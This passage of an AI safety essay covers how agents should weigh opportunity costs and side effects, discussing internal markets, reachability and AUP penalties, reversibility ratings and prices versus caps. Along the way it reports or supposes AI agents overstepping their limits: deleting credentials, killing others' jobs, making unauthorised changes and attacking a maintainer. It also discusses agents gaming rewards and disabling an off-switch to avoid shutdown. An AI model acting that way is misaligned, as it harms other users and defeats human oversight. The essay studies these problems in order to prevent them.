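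Sometimes the larger goal also requires an agent to obstruct a colleague. One comment describes a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation, which makes the other chefs' immediate goals impossible until it reopens. The hung cluster could be similar. If no team can start new jobs until someone restarts it, killing the few jobs still running may be best for the company.

Another comment explains the cook's restraint differently. A larger goal usually produces several subgoals at once, and none is important enough to override the rest. On this view, instrumental goals are not especially mild. If the repair were the only way to save the company from bankruptcy that evening, an agent devoted to the company would take the whole cluster. Weighing opportunity costs would lead to the same answer.

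The argument is weakest where agents have opponents, and one commenter pointed out that it breaks down in war and law enforcement. Someone whose opponent is trying to drain their resources has reason to build up reserves, act unpredictably and assume that any inconvenience is deliberate. Many weapons also destroy whatever else is nearby. Others replied that some important work, such as AI safety research, involves far less opposition, and that people fighting an opponent still have reason to avoid side effects. The commenter answered by citing the damage done by the world wars and the strain that fighting an infection puts on the body.

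The objection may apply even to a software repair. Few bounded tasks involve a real enemy, but an agent that wrongly believes it has one may behave in the same way, as the agents that fought over the Python program did.

If one agent becomes so powerful that nobody else's goals can constrain it, whether it keeps economising depends on why it held back before. A chef who was considerate because he needed the other chefs' help has less reason to be considerate once he no longer needs it. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed still has good reason to leave them some eggs.

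### A market inside the agent

One commenter proposed using prices in place of Wentworth and Lorell's constraints. For example, a single AI that runs a whole economy of robots but can't plan all their movements together could set up an imaginary market in its planning, with a current price for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else that is scarce. It would go through its decisions one at a time, make any change that was profitable at those prices, update the prices and repeat the process.

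Suppose ore is priced at $50 a tonne. A robot that digs a tenth of a tonne an hour earns $5, while one doing repairs earns $14, so the AI moves robots from digging to repairs. Ore then becomes scarce and its price rises. If repairs still earn $14 an hour, the AI stops moving robots once ore reaches $140 a tonne. Under suitable conditions, prices found this way support the best overall allocation, by the duality described earlier.

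The commenter would price harms too. The AI could invent permits to pollute the air or make noise, charge its own projects for them, and add a new price whenever it noticed a harm it had missed. Real permit schemes have to cope with people who hide information or quarrel over who gets the permits, but those problems don't arise when a single planner fills every role. Being corrigible would then mean respecting a particular system of property rights. One of the essay's authors welcomed this version and said they hadn't really expected hard constraints to appear. The hope would be that planners with very different top-level goals arrive at similar property rights, so that an agent respecting them would leave room for most other plans.

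In reply, the critic of constraints called the market a useful way to see the problem but pointed out that finding the right price can be harder than avoiding the harm. People react in complex and chaotic ways to what an AI does, and there may be no practical way to put a price on damage to the AI's reputation. The AI might do better to start from overly cautious behaviour and consider each departure from it separately. That approach seems right for the coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer. If it had priced his goodwill at $50, it might have decided the post was worth it.

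At least one company runs something like an internal market with real people. Econlib, drawing on a *Financial Times* report of May 2025, describes Disco, which makes three-quarters of the world's machines for cutting and grinding semiconductors. Since 2011, its employees have chosen their own tasks, earned an internal currency called Will for doing them, and bid against colleagues at auction. So an internal market can last for years in a successful company, though Disco might have done equally well without one. Disco's employees have their own reasons for wanting Will, whereas nobody in the commenter's imaginary market has interests.

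When agents have interests of their own, prices can partly make up for the lack of a shared goal. A classic economic theorem gives conditions under which market prices lead even entirely selfish people to use resources efficiently, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) shows that the same would hold in an economy of AI systems if humans could understand and predict exactly what each system would do. No one can do that for current models. Szentes also considers machines that build other machines, where a market equilibrium is stable only if market forces contain the spread of machines whose code has changed slightly.

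By May 2026 the debate had moved from the resources an agent takes to its influence on what people want. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, groups Wentworth and Lorell's idea with proposals to minimise an AI's impact. Byrnes objects that such proposals can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, because both change people's goals, and even plain facts can change them a great deal.

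An agent can lower the opportunity cost of a resource by talking to the people who want it. Suppose the repair agent tells another team that its four o'clock test contains a mistake and is bound to fail. If that is true, the team cancels the test, and the agent can use the hour without depriving anyone of it. If the agent instead talks the team out of caring about its release, using the hour also appears to have no opportunity cost, because in both cases the agent obstructs no plan that anyone still holds.

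One remedy would be an AI that is indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes rejects this, arguing that an AI can't explain something new and difficult well without caring whether the listener understands, and that beliefs and desires are hard to separate. He is writing about a hypothetical AI modelled on the human brain and doesn't claim to have a solution. For an ordinary repair, the company could avoid much of the problem by setting the price of cluster time before the agent contacts the other teams.

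### Whose wider goals set the price?

The critic of constraints also asked why the restaurant in the story had no owner. The chefs spare the eggs for the restaurant's sake, but somebody has to decide what counts as its success. With AI agents, the question is whether the other uses of a machine-hour are valuable to the agent or to its principal.

Suppose the repair agent has acquired a research interest of its own, which nobody at the company asked for or wants. The two of them would then value the next machine-hour differently:

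| Other use of the machine-hour | Value to the company | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another team's test | $8.33 | $0 |
| The agent's own research | $0 | $20 |
| Opportunity cost (the best other use) | $8.33 | $20 |

Task A from the earlier example is worth 60 ln(1 + *x*) dollars to the company if it gets *x* hours. At the company's price of $8.33 an hour, the agent should use 6.2 hours, which makes the task worth about $118. At its own price of $20 an hour, the agent stops after two hours, and the task is worth only $66. If it spends the other 4.2 hours on its research, the company has lost about $52. On a day when the agent has no research to do, its own opportunity cost is zero, so it takes all ten hours and leaves none for the other team. An agent with wider goals does economise, but it uses too few hours on some days and too many on others because it goes by its own opportunity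 cost instead of the company's.

The developer would find the first of these errors hard to spot, because an agent that stops after two hours to save the company money leaves the same record of the repair as one that stops to save time for itself. The developer could tell them apart by checking what happened to the remaining hours, or by asking the agent what price it used.

An agent can economise without being told even if it has no secret project. A model's supplier may prefer shorter answers because they free computing capacity for other customers. If training makes the model economise according to the value the supplier places on that capacity, a customer who pays a flat monthly fee may get less careful work than they would have chosen. The supplier's valuation may be reasonable, since the capacity is scarce and other people want it, but the customer should probably know whose valuation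 the model uses.

Giving the agent no independent ends is one way to remove its column from the table. Potham and Harms (2025) propose Corrigibility as a Singular Target, an approach in which a model's overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. Staying in operation would matter only as a means of maintaining that control. A spare machine-hour would be worth whatever the principals could do with it, so the agent would have no reason to save hours for itself.

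This still leaves out anyone the principal leaves out. If the principal is the developer alone, the other teams may be left out, and even if the principal is the whole company, outsiders such as Hugging Face are left out.

### When saving becomes an end in itself

A designer who can't give an agent the right wider goals may reward it for saving resources instead. The agent may then start to treat saving, which is only a means, as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this mistake in reward functions generally in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. The assistant can't tell which is true from her choices alone.

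Their main example has three states. In the common state, nothing happens and the reward is 0. From there, the agent can try to reach an instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step but can get to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward *M* and sends the agent back to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can leave again. The best policy is to keep repeating this cycle.

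A state's reward, *r*, is what the agent gets while it is there. Its value, *V*, also counts the rewards that the state leads to, measured against the best long-run average. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value. Marklund and colleagues consider a proxy that mixes the two,

*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

where β is the share of value in the mixture. (Rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it makes no difference.)

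Suppose *M* is 100 and the agent waits an average of 100 steps to leave the common state. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. With β at 3%, the proxy gives about 1.94 a step for staying in the instrumental state and about 1.00 a step for going round. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore enters the instrumental state and stays there. Its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest of any policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed share of value, however small, if *M* is large enough and the wait long enough.

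Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can produce this mixture, because people judge a situation partly by where it is likely to lead. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained with a learned reward on the game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The reward function had apparently learned to give credit for getting closer to the key, and the agent could collect that credit indefinitely.

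Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the agent can't often reach the most rewarding states but can easily return to useful, unrewarding ones. They don't discuss resource penalties, but an unused machine-hour is also a means in this sense, because it has value only if it leaves room for another task.

Suppose a designer gives the repair agent $1 of reward for every dollar of its budget that it doesn't spend. If the agent can request its own budget, it can ask for $10,000, do nothing, return the money and collect ten times what a correct repair is worth, as often as it likes. A reward for keeping the cluster's load low could be worse, because the agent could earn it by killing the other teams' jobs, even though the point of keeping load low is to leave machines free for those jobs.

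A fairly simple fix for the budget problem is to deduct $1 of reward for every dollar the agent requests and give it back for every dollar the agent returns. An agent that requests $10,000 and returns it all then gains nothing, and one that spends $3 loses $3 of reward. This resembles a method for rewarding progress that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which Marklund and colleagues cite because it doesn't change which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains credit when it moves towards a goal and loses the same credit when it moves away, so it can't gain by going back and forth.

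The cluster needs a different fix, because the value of a free machine-hour depends on who is waiting for it. The task should penalise the agent for the opportunity cost of the hours it takes. If the agent kills the other teams' jobs, the task should penalise it for the lost work instead of rewarding it for the empty machines.

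## How can an agent count costs that nobody has priced?

Penalising an agent for lost work requires putting a value on that work, and often nobody has done so. When Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a folder of five files to tidy, three of the agents deleted the only copy of the access credentials for a live system. A charge for disk space would not have reflected that loss, just as it would not have for the company's test data.

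AI safety researchers have tried to estimate unpriced costs with side-effect penalties, most of which lower the agent's score when an action reduces what the agent could do next. These penalties resemble a charge for opportunity cost, but they count lost possibilities instead of dollars. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of someone who goes hiking and so can't get to the airport as quickly.

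Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

*r* − β *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, and *s*′ is a baseline state. The function *d* measures how far the two states differ, and β sets how much the difference matters. Suppose a robot loses 5 points for breaking something. It will go around a vase if walking through it would save only 1 point's worth of time, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

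### Which states can the agent still reach?

Relative reachability measures how much harder an action makes it to get to other states. Let *N* be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state *x* to state *y*. The reachability of *y* from *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ]

where the agent takes the best route and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| possible states:

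*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

Suppose a folder holds two files that nobody can replace. The folder has four possible states, since each file is either there or gone. If the agent leaves both files alone, it can still reach all four. If it deletes one, it can reach only two, so with γ = 1 the average loss is 0.5. If it deletes both, it can reach only one, and the average loss is 0.75.

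A simpler penalty checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It applies in full once the agent can't, so an agent that has to delete one file gets no further penalty for deleting the other. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties on a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves the box somewhere the agent can still move it, but neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. The agent took the short route under the simpler penalty and the longer one under relative reachability.

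Relative reachability still undercounts large losses. With ten irreplaceable files, the penalty is 0.5 for deleting the first but only about 0.001 for deleting the last, because few states are still reachable by then. The average also weights all states equally, so the penalty for deleting the credentials is no larger than for deleting a forgotten draft. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback, but choosing those weights is much like setting prices.

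### Compared with what?

Many of the problems with these penalties come from the choice of baseline. One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a customer. Agents with this baseline and a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, although this did nothing for their task, because the world could never return to its starting state once the customer ate the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. On the shared cluster, such an agent might have a reason to stop other teams' jobs from finishing.

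Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt that was about to break it. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, several versions of the penalty kept penalizing the agent while the vase stayed whole, so the agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A repair agent could similarly fix the program, collect its reward and break the program again.

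The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in the box, sushi and vase tests. But the baseline needs a forecast to detect delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, by the time the vase lands, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase.

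*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where even forecasting works badly. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. The paper therefore recommends comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, even though that baseline led the other agent to put its vase back on the belt.

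The recommendations conflict because closing the door and putting the vase back both undo something the agent caused, but the first undoes an accident and the second undoes the purpose of the task. No choice of baseline lets the agent distinguish the two.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. According to the 2018 paper, the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to work out the equivalent for every kind of task.

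### Saving something for the next task

The 2020 paper also gives a clearer reason to care about which states remain reachable: the principal will probably have other tasks for the agent in the same place. It adds a reward for being able to do them,

*r*_aux(*s*) = β *D*(*s*) Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*)

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is task *i*, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) = E[γᴺ] falls with the number of steps *N* that the task would take from state *s*. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

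Suppose the repair agent can gain $100 on its current task by deleting the company's test data to free disk space. The next task is equally likely to need the test data or the space. If the agent keeps the data, a task that needs the data will take 10 steps and one that needs the space will take 30. If it deletes the data, a task that needs the data becomes impossible and one that needs the space takes 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, the expected value of the next task is 0.82 if the agent keeps the data and 0.48 if it deletes it. The agent therefore keeps the data if β is more than about $289.

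An agent with only this reward would still take the sushi, because a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task and give credit for a future task only once both agents could have finished it. In the disk example, the imagined agent would need 30 steps to find space, so the real agent gets no credit for being able to find it in 5. When nothing happens by chance, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

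In tests on small grids, an exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects in the sushi restaurant, a vase room, the box puzzle and a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start did no better than an unpenalised agent on either puzzle. Collecting a coin already made returning impossible, so trapping the boxes didn't reduce its reward any further. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without a penalty.

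*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) makes the link to opportunity cost more direct by estimating the expected cost of later tasks. In one example, a robot has to clear a block out of a red area. A planner that considers only the current task puts the block in the blue area and has to move it again when the next task needs that space. The anticipatory planner accepts a small extra cost to put the block somewhere out of the way. A repair agent could similarly estimate how many extra dollars the next few repairs will cost because of the condition in which it leaves the machines.

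### Counting the agent's other goals

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the value the agent could get on goal *i* by taking action *a* in state *s* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ is the weight. The auxiliary goals need not include anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one of their tests five were enough, presumably because a broken machine or a trapped crate makes many goals harder to achieve.

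AUP penalises gains in what an agent could achieve, as well as losses. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch would increase what the agent could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues ran five small tests, one of which had an off-switch. An AUP agent with a perfect model of its surroundings passed all five. Agents using a version that penalised only losses, or the original form of relative reachability, disabled the switch. The drawback is that AUP also penalises useful gains, such as when an agent clears old logs and makes its later work easier.

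The penalty is small for anything the agent can quickly reverse. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a bound on how much the best attainable value can differ between two states. If the agent can certainly get from either state to the other within *k* steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

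Suppose an agent can switch an idle machine off in one minute and back on in ten. With one step a minute and a discount factor of γ = 0.996, switching the machine off or on can change any goal's value by at most about 9.8, out of a possible 250.

That paper also tested AUP on SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. A careless move can set off changes that spread across the grid. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that its reward ignores. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, noted that penalties like AUP's needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

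| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP used a single auxiliary goal here, which the program generated from random exploration. An agent with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered about and earned nothing. These results are good evidence that a general penalty can prevent damage that nobody listed in advance. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in new surroundings, because the agents in the main comparison played the same levels they had trained on.

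### What would AUP charge for the restart?

When the cluster hangs, the repair agent estimates that its patch has a 90% chance of working. Restarting the cluster would let the agent run a test and raise that chance to 99%. The increase is worth $90 to the company, but the restart would kill the other teams' jobs. Suppose AUP uses three auxiliary goals and measures each as the agent's chance of achieving it by five o'clock.

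| Auxiliary goal | Wait one minute | Restart now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a test on the cluster | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Clear old logs from the shared disk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Write a report using the morning job's results | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The changes add up to 0.82 and the values for waiting to 2.68, so the penalty is 0.306λ. If λ is $1,000, the restart costs $306 and the agent doesn't restart the cluster. Without the third goal, the restart costs $11 and the agent goes ahead. The agent's decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether one of the goals happens to involve somebody else's job.

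Even with the third goal, the charge doesn't depend on what the job is worth. It is $306 whether the other team would lose $20 or $20,000, and it doesn't change if the restart kills five more jobs that none of the goals involve. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

Suppose the agent has a saved copy of the morning job's inputs and could rerun it elsewhere by five with the same 80% chance of success. The third change falls to zero and the restart costs about $7. But the agent has no reason to rerun the job, and the other team may not have the inputs. Under AUP, the results count as safe because the *agent* could still get them.

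### Whose options count?

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this gap by counting what others can still achieve. When the agent's task ends in state *s*′, its final reward is

α₁ *r*₁ + γ α₂ Σ *P*(*V*) *V*(*s*′)

where *r*₁ is the agent's own reward for the last step. Each *V* is a guess at how much value someone else could get from state *s*′, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's. An agent with α₂ = 0 ignores other people.

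One of their experiments resembles the shared cluster. Two agents each need to build a box in a factory with only one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it whenever α₂ is more than 1/90. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent waits for the second to use the key. Waiting lowers the first agent's score by another 8 points and raises the second's by 8, so their total stays at −58.

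A coefficient that is too high can be wasteful. In another example, people lose 20 points when someone walks through their garden. An agent that weights the garden owner's points ten times as heavily as its own spends 50 points on a fence to keep a third agent out.

In the restart example, suppose the morning job would be worth $400 to its team if it finished by five, and has an 80% chance of doing so. The restart costs that team an expected $320 but lets another team start a waiting test worth $50. With equal weights and no discounting, the net charge is $270, which exceeds the $90 the agent would gain, so the agent should not restart. If the morning job were worth only $40, the restart would give the other teams a net benefit of $18, and the agent should go ahead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the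 start, which suits a principal who wants the agent to avoid harm but not seek out people to help.

When values are in dollars and weighted equally, this method charges the opportunity cost itself, so it needs the same information that was missing before. The paper doesn't explain how to get realistic estimates of other people's values, though it mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. For the cluster, the agent could read the job queue or ask the owner of the morning job what a delay would cost. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes a shortcut in which an agent projects some of its own rewards onto others. That might work between two robots that both need a charger, but a repair agent has no release date of its own, so it has no comparable reward to project onto someone who does.

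Penalizing harm only at the end can also let an agent avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the agent receives a negative reward at every step and doesn't discount future rewards. They concede that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, in which case weighting them equally has no clear meaning.

### The weight is a price

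Someone still has to choose β, λ or α₂ in all these methods. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score. That score already included the side effects, so they could find the right weight only because they knew which behaviour they wanted. A company that could score side effects this way could include them directly in the objective.

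The 2020 paper instead used the highest β that still let the agent complete, or nearly complete, its task. This is cautious, but it makes the weight depend on how much penalty the task can tolerate. Using the cluster would therefore carry a larger penalty in a valuable repair than in a minor one, even if both did the same damage. Too high a weight can also stop the agent from working at all. In SafeLife, AUP became more cautious when λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at still higher values the agent stopped moving.

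*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty and adjusts λ as the agent works, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it slightly after a harmless one. If the target is harm in 5% of actions, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Someone still has to choose the target rate and identify which actions were harmful.

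### From penalties to undoing

These formulas are hard to use with current language-model agents. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is practical only on small grids, and nobody can list the states of a company's computer systems. Training on a penalty changes the model, but the trained model may not give side effects the weight that the formula gives them. Turner later added a warning to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a web post about the SafeLife paper, that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals.

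Much of the recent work still studies reversibility but drops the reward formula. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a graded reversibility score before the agent makes the call. It also describes STRATUS, a system that keeps a list of the agent's actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether the agent can reverse their effects on the world. It leaves out tokens and time, because the agent can't get them back and they don't affect whether it should undo something. Leaving them out is reasonable when planning an undo, but an agent that used the same test before acting would give an hour on a busy cluster the same zero weight as an hour on an idle one.

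*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates actions by how reversible they are, from R0, which includes simple reading, to R4, which includes sending information to outsiders. It cites relative reachability as an earlier approach to the same problem. An action counts as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent concerned can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Killing a job with no saved checkpoint fails the first condition. The classes don't measure the size of the harm, and Waghmare and Sufi say the classes can't replace an assessment of severity.

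Classifying an action also takes judgement. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools and exactly matched the draft ratings on only 75. Most of the others moved to a higher class, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

Their experiments also show that undoing an action can harm other people. In one set, an agent edited a file and then someone else made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but did not merge them when they overlapped. This is the starting-state problem again, because restoring the original state also removes whatever other people have done since.

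*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates what agents can do by estimating their *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next, and warns that optimising for it could encourage unsafe exploration. Empowerment would also be a poor basis for a side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent that destroyed a vase but gained an equally useful option would have as much empowerment as before.

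Another approach is to count unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each run, it listed the changes the model made, excluding those the user had authorised and minor bookkeeping. At least one change remained in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

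Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. A user might ask the model to forward Alice's email about a plan when there are two such emails. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they made a change without asking 38.8% of the time. Even when the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

This count doesn't require choosing a baseline state, but it doesn't measure how serious the damage is. An unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. The downside of prevention is easier to see. In a smaller test with three models, requiring confirmation reduced the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Suppose a model makes an unauthorised change in 20 of every 100 tasks. If confirmation prevents 12 of those changes but leaves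 15 more tasks unfinished, it is worthwhile only if an unauthorised change does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a completed task does good.

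## Should the objective contain a price or a hard limit?

A weight on side effects works as a price, because the agent may do the damage whenever its task gains enough. A designer who doesn't want to leave that choice to the agent can set a limit instead. Let *V*(π) be the expected value of plan π's result and *K*(π) the expected amount of some outside resource that the plan uses. With a price of λ per unit, the agent's problem is to

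maximise *V*(π) − λ*K*(π)

With a limit of *B* units, it is to

maximise *V*(π), subject to *K*(π) ≤ *B*

In the repair example, a price of $1 per check and a limit of three both lead the agent to make three checks. When returns diminish smoothly, every limit has a price that produces the same plan, namely the resource's shadow price at that limit.

The plans differ if the designer has misjudged the task. Suppose the fault is harder than expected, so that each check only halves the chance of failure. An agent charged $1 a check makes nine checks, and the repair has a net value of $989. Under the limit, the agent stops after three checks with a one-in-eight chance of failure, and the net value is $872. If the fault is so easy that one check is enough, the agent charged for checks stops there, while the agent under the limit has no reason to skip the other two.

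The price does better in both cases if a check really costs other people $1. But if each further check multiplies the other teams' loss by ten, as in the earlier table, an agent that makes nine checks causes a loss of $100 million. The limit of three checks keeps the loss to $100, however hard the fault is.

A designer can also set a minimum standard and minimise the resources used to meet it. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) does this for language models, shortening their answers as long as performance stays above a threshold. This suits work that has to meet a standard, but it doesn't cap spending. For example, a 99.9% chance of success takes three checks on the ordinary fault and ten on the hard one.

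### Prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when setting a price does better than ordering a fixed amount, and when it does worse. A planner in a large organisation has to control one activity, and can either name a price and let the producer choose the amount, or order a fixed amount. A planner who knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result either way, and would need the same information for both. The methods differ because the planner has to commit before knowing the producer's costs, which the producer can discover later.

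For an agent on a shared cluster, the activity is leaving machine-hours for other people. Its cost is the value the task loses, and its benefit goes to the other teams. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″)

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, *C*″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and *B*″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is negative when benefits diminish. The formula is easier to read in terms of hours used. Let *v* be the rate at which the task's marginal value falls with each hour, and *h* the rate at which the harm from each further hour rises. Then *C*″ = *v*, *B*″ = −*h*, and

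Δ = σ²(*v* − *h*)/(2*v*²)

A price is better if the task's marginal value falls faster than the marginal harm rises, and a fixed quantity is better if the harm rises faster.

Suppose that after *x* hours, further cluster time is worth 14 − *x* dollars an hour to the repair on average. On a given day the value is equally likely to be $2 higher or lower, and only the agent finds out which. So σ² is 4 and *v* is 1. If each hour costs the other teams $8, the company could charge $8 an hour or cap use at six hours.

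Under the cap, the agent uses six hours every day. Under the price, it uses eight hours when its work is worth more and four when it is worth less. On the better day, the two extra hours produce $18 of value and cost the other teams $16. On the worse day, using two fewer hours gives up $14 of value and saves the other teams $16. The price therefore yields $2 more than the cap on each day, which matches the formula with *h* = 0.

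Now suppose the hourly harm rises by $4 with each further hour, from nothing at four hours to $8 at six and $16 at eight. On the better day, the two extra hours still produce $18 of value but now cost the other teams $24. On the worse day, the agent gives up $14 of value to save them only $8. The cap is $6 better on each day, which matches the formula with *h* = 4.

Uncertainty about the harm favours neither method unless the harm is correlated with the task's value. If the harm tends to be low when the task's value is high, the case for a price gets stronger. For example, if each hour does $6 of harm on the better day and $10 on the worse one, an $8 price does $6 better than the cap. If harm and value rise together, the case for a cap gets stronger. With $10 on the better day and $6 on the worse one, the same price does $2 worse than the cap, because the agent uses more time when everyone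 else needs it most. This could easily happen just before a release, when every team's tests become urgent at once.

The case for a price is stronger when there are many independent users. If the company splits the same work among *n* equal tasks whose values vary independently, the price's advantage in the rising-harm example becomes 2 − 8/*n* dollars. With more than four tasks, the price does better than the limit, because high demand from some tasks offsets low demand from others. This effect disappears if the tasks' values all move together. It may also be weak for agents that run on the same model, since they may all overestimate the value of one more test together.

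Weitzman also thought a price could go disastrously wrong in more situations than a fixed quantity could. Uncertainty about how strongly the producer will respond to a price strengthens the case for a quantity, and that uncertainty is large for AI agents. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls might not have responded to a price at all, whereas a limit on calls would have stopped it.

Weitzman remarked that private companies almost never use internal prices to allocate resources. Ford and General Motors had run a few limited trials and gone back to ordinary planning. Disco's internal auctions are an exception. Software can also change a price every minute, which managers in 1974 could not do.

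### Tokens and crowded services

Weitzman's examples included polluting factories and ball bearings, so extending the argument to AI agents is an inference. Tokens look like a good case for a price because a supplier normally sells as many as the principal wants at a published rate, so the millionth costs about as much as the first. Weitzman's paper covers this situation directly. If an organisation can buy and sell any amount of something outside at a fixed price, each extra unit adds the same benefit. The argument fails once the principal reaches a rate limit or runs out of money.

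A hard limit seems to suit a shared service close to overload, where a small increase in load can add many requests to the queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a service that is busy for a share *u* of the time has an average of *u*/(1 − *u*) requests waiting or in progress. Increasing the load from 50% to 55% raises that average from 1 to about 1.2, while increasing it from 90% to 95% raises it from 9 to 19.

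Services can also fail altogether. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents put so much sustained load on an internal service for installing software packages that it went down on 4 July. An agent that paid a fixed price per request would have had no reason to slow down as the service neared failure.

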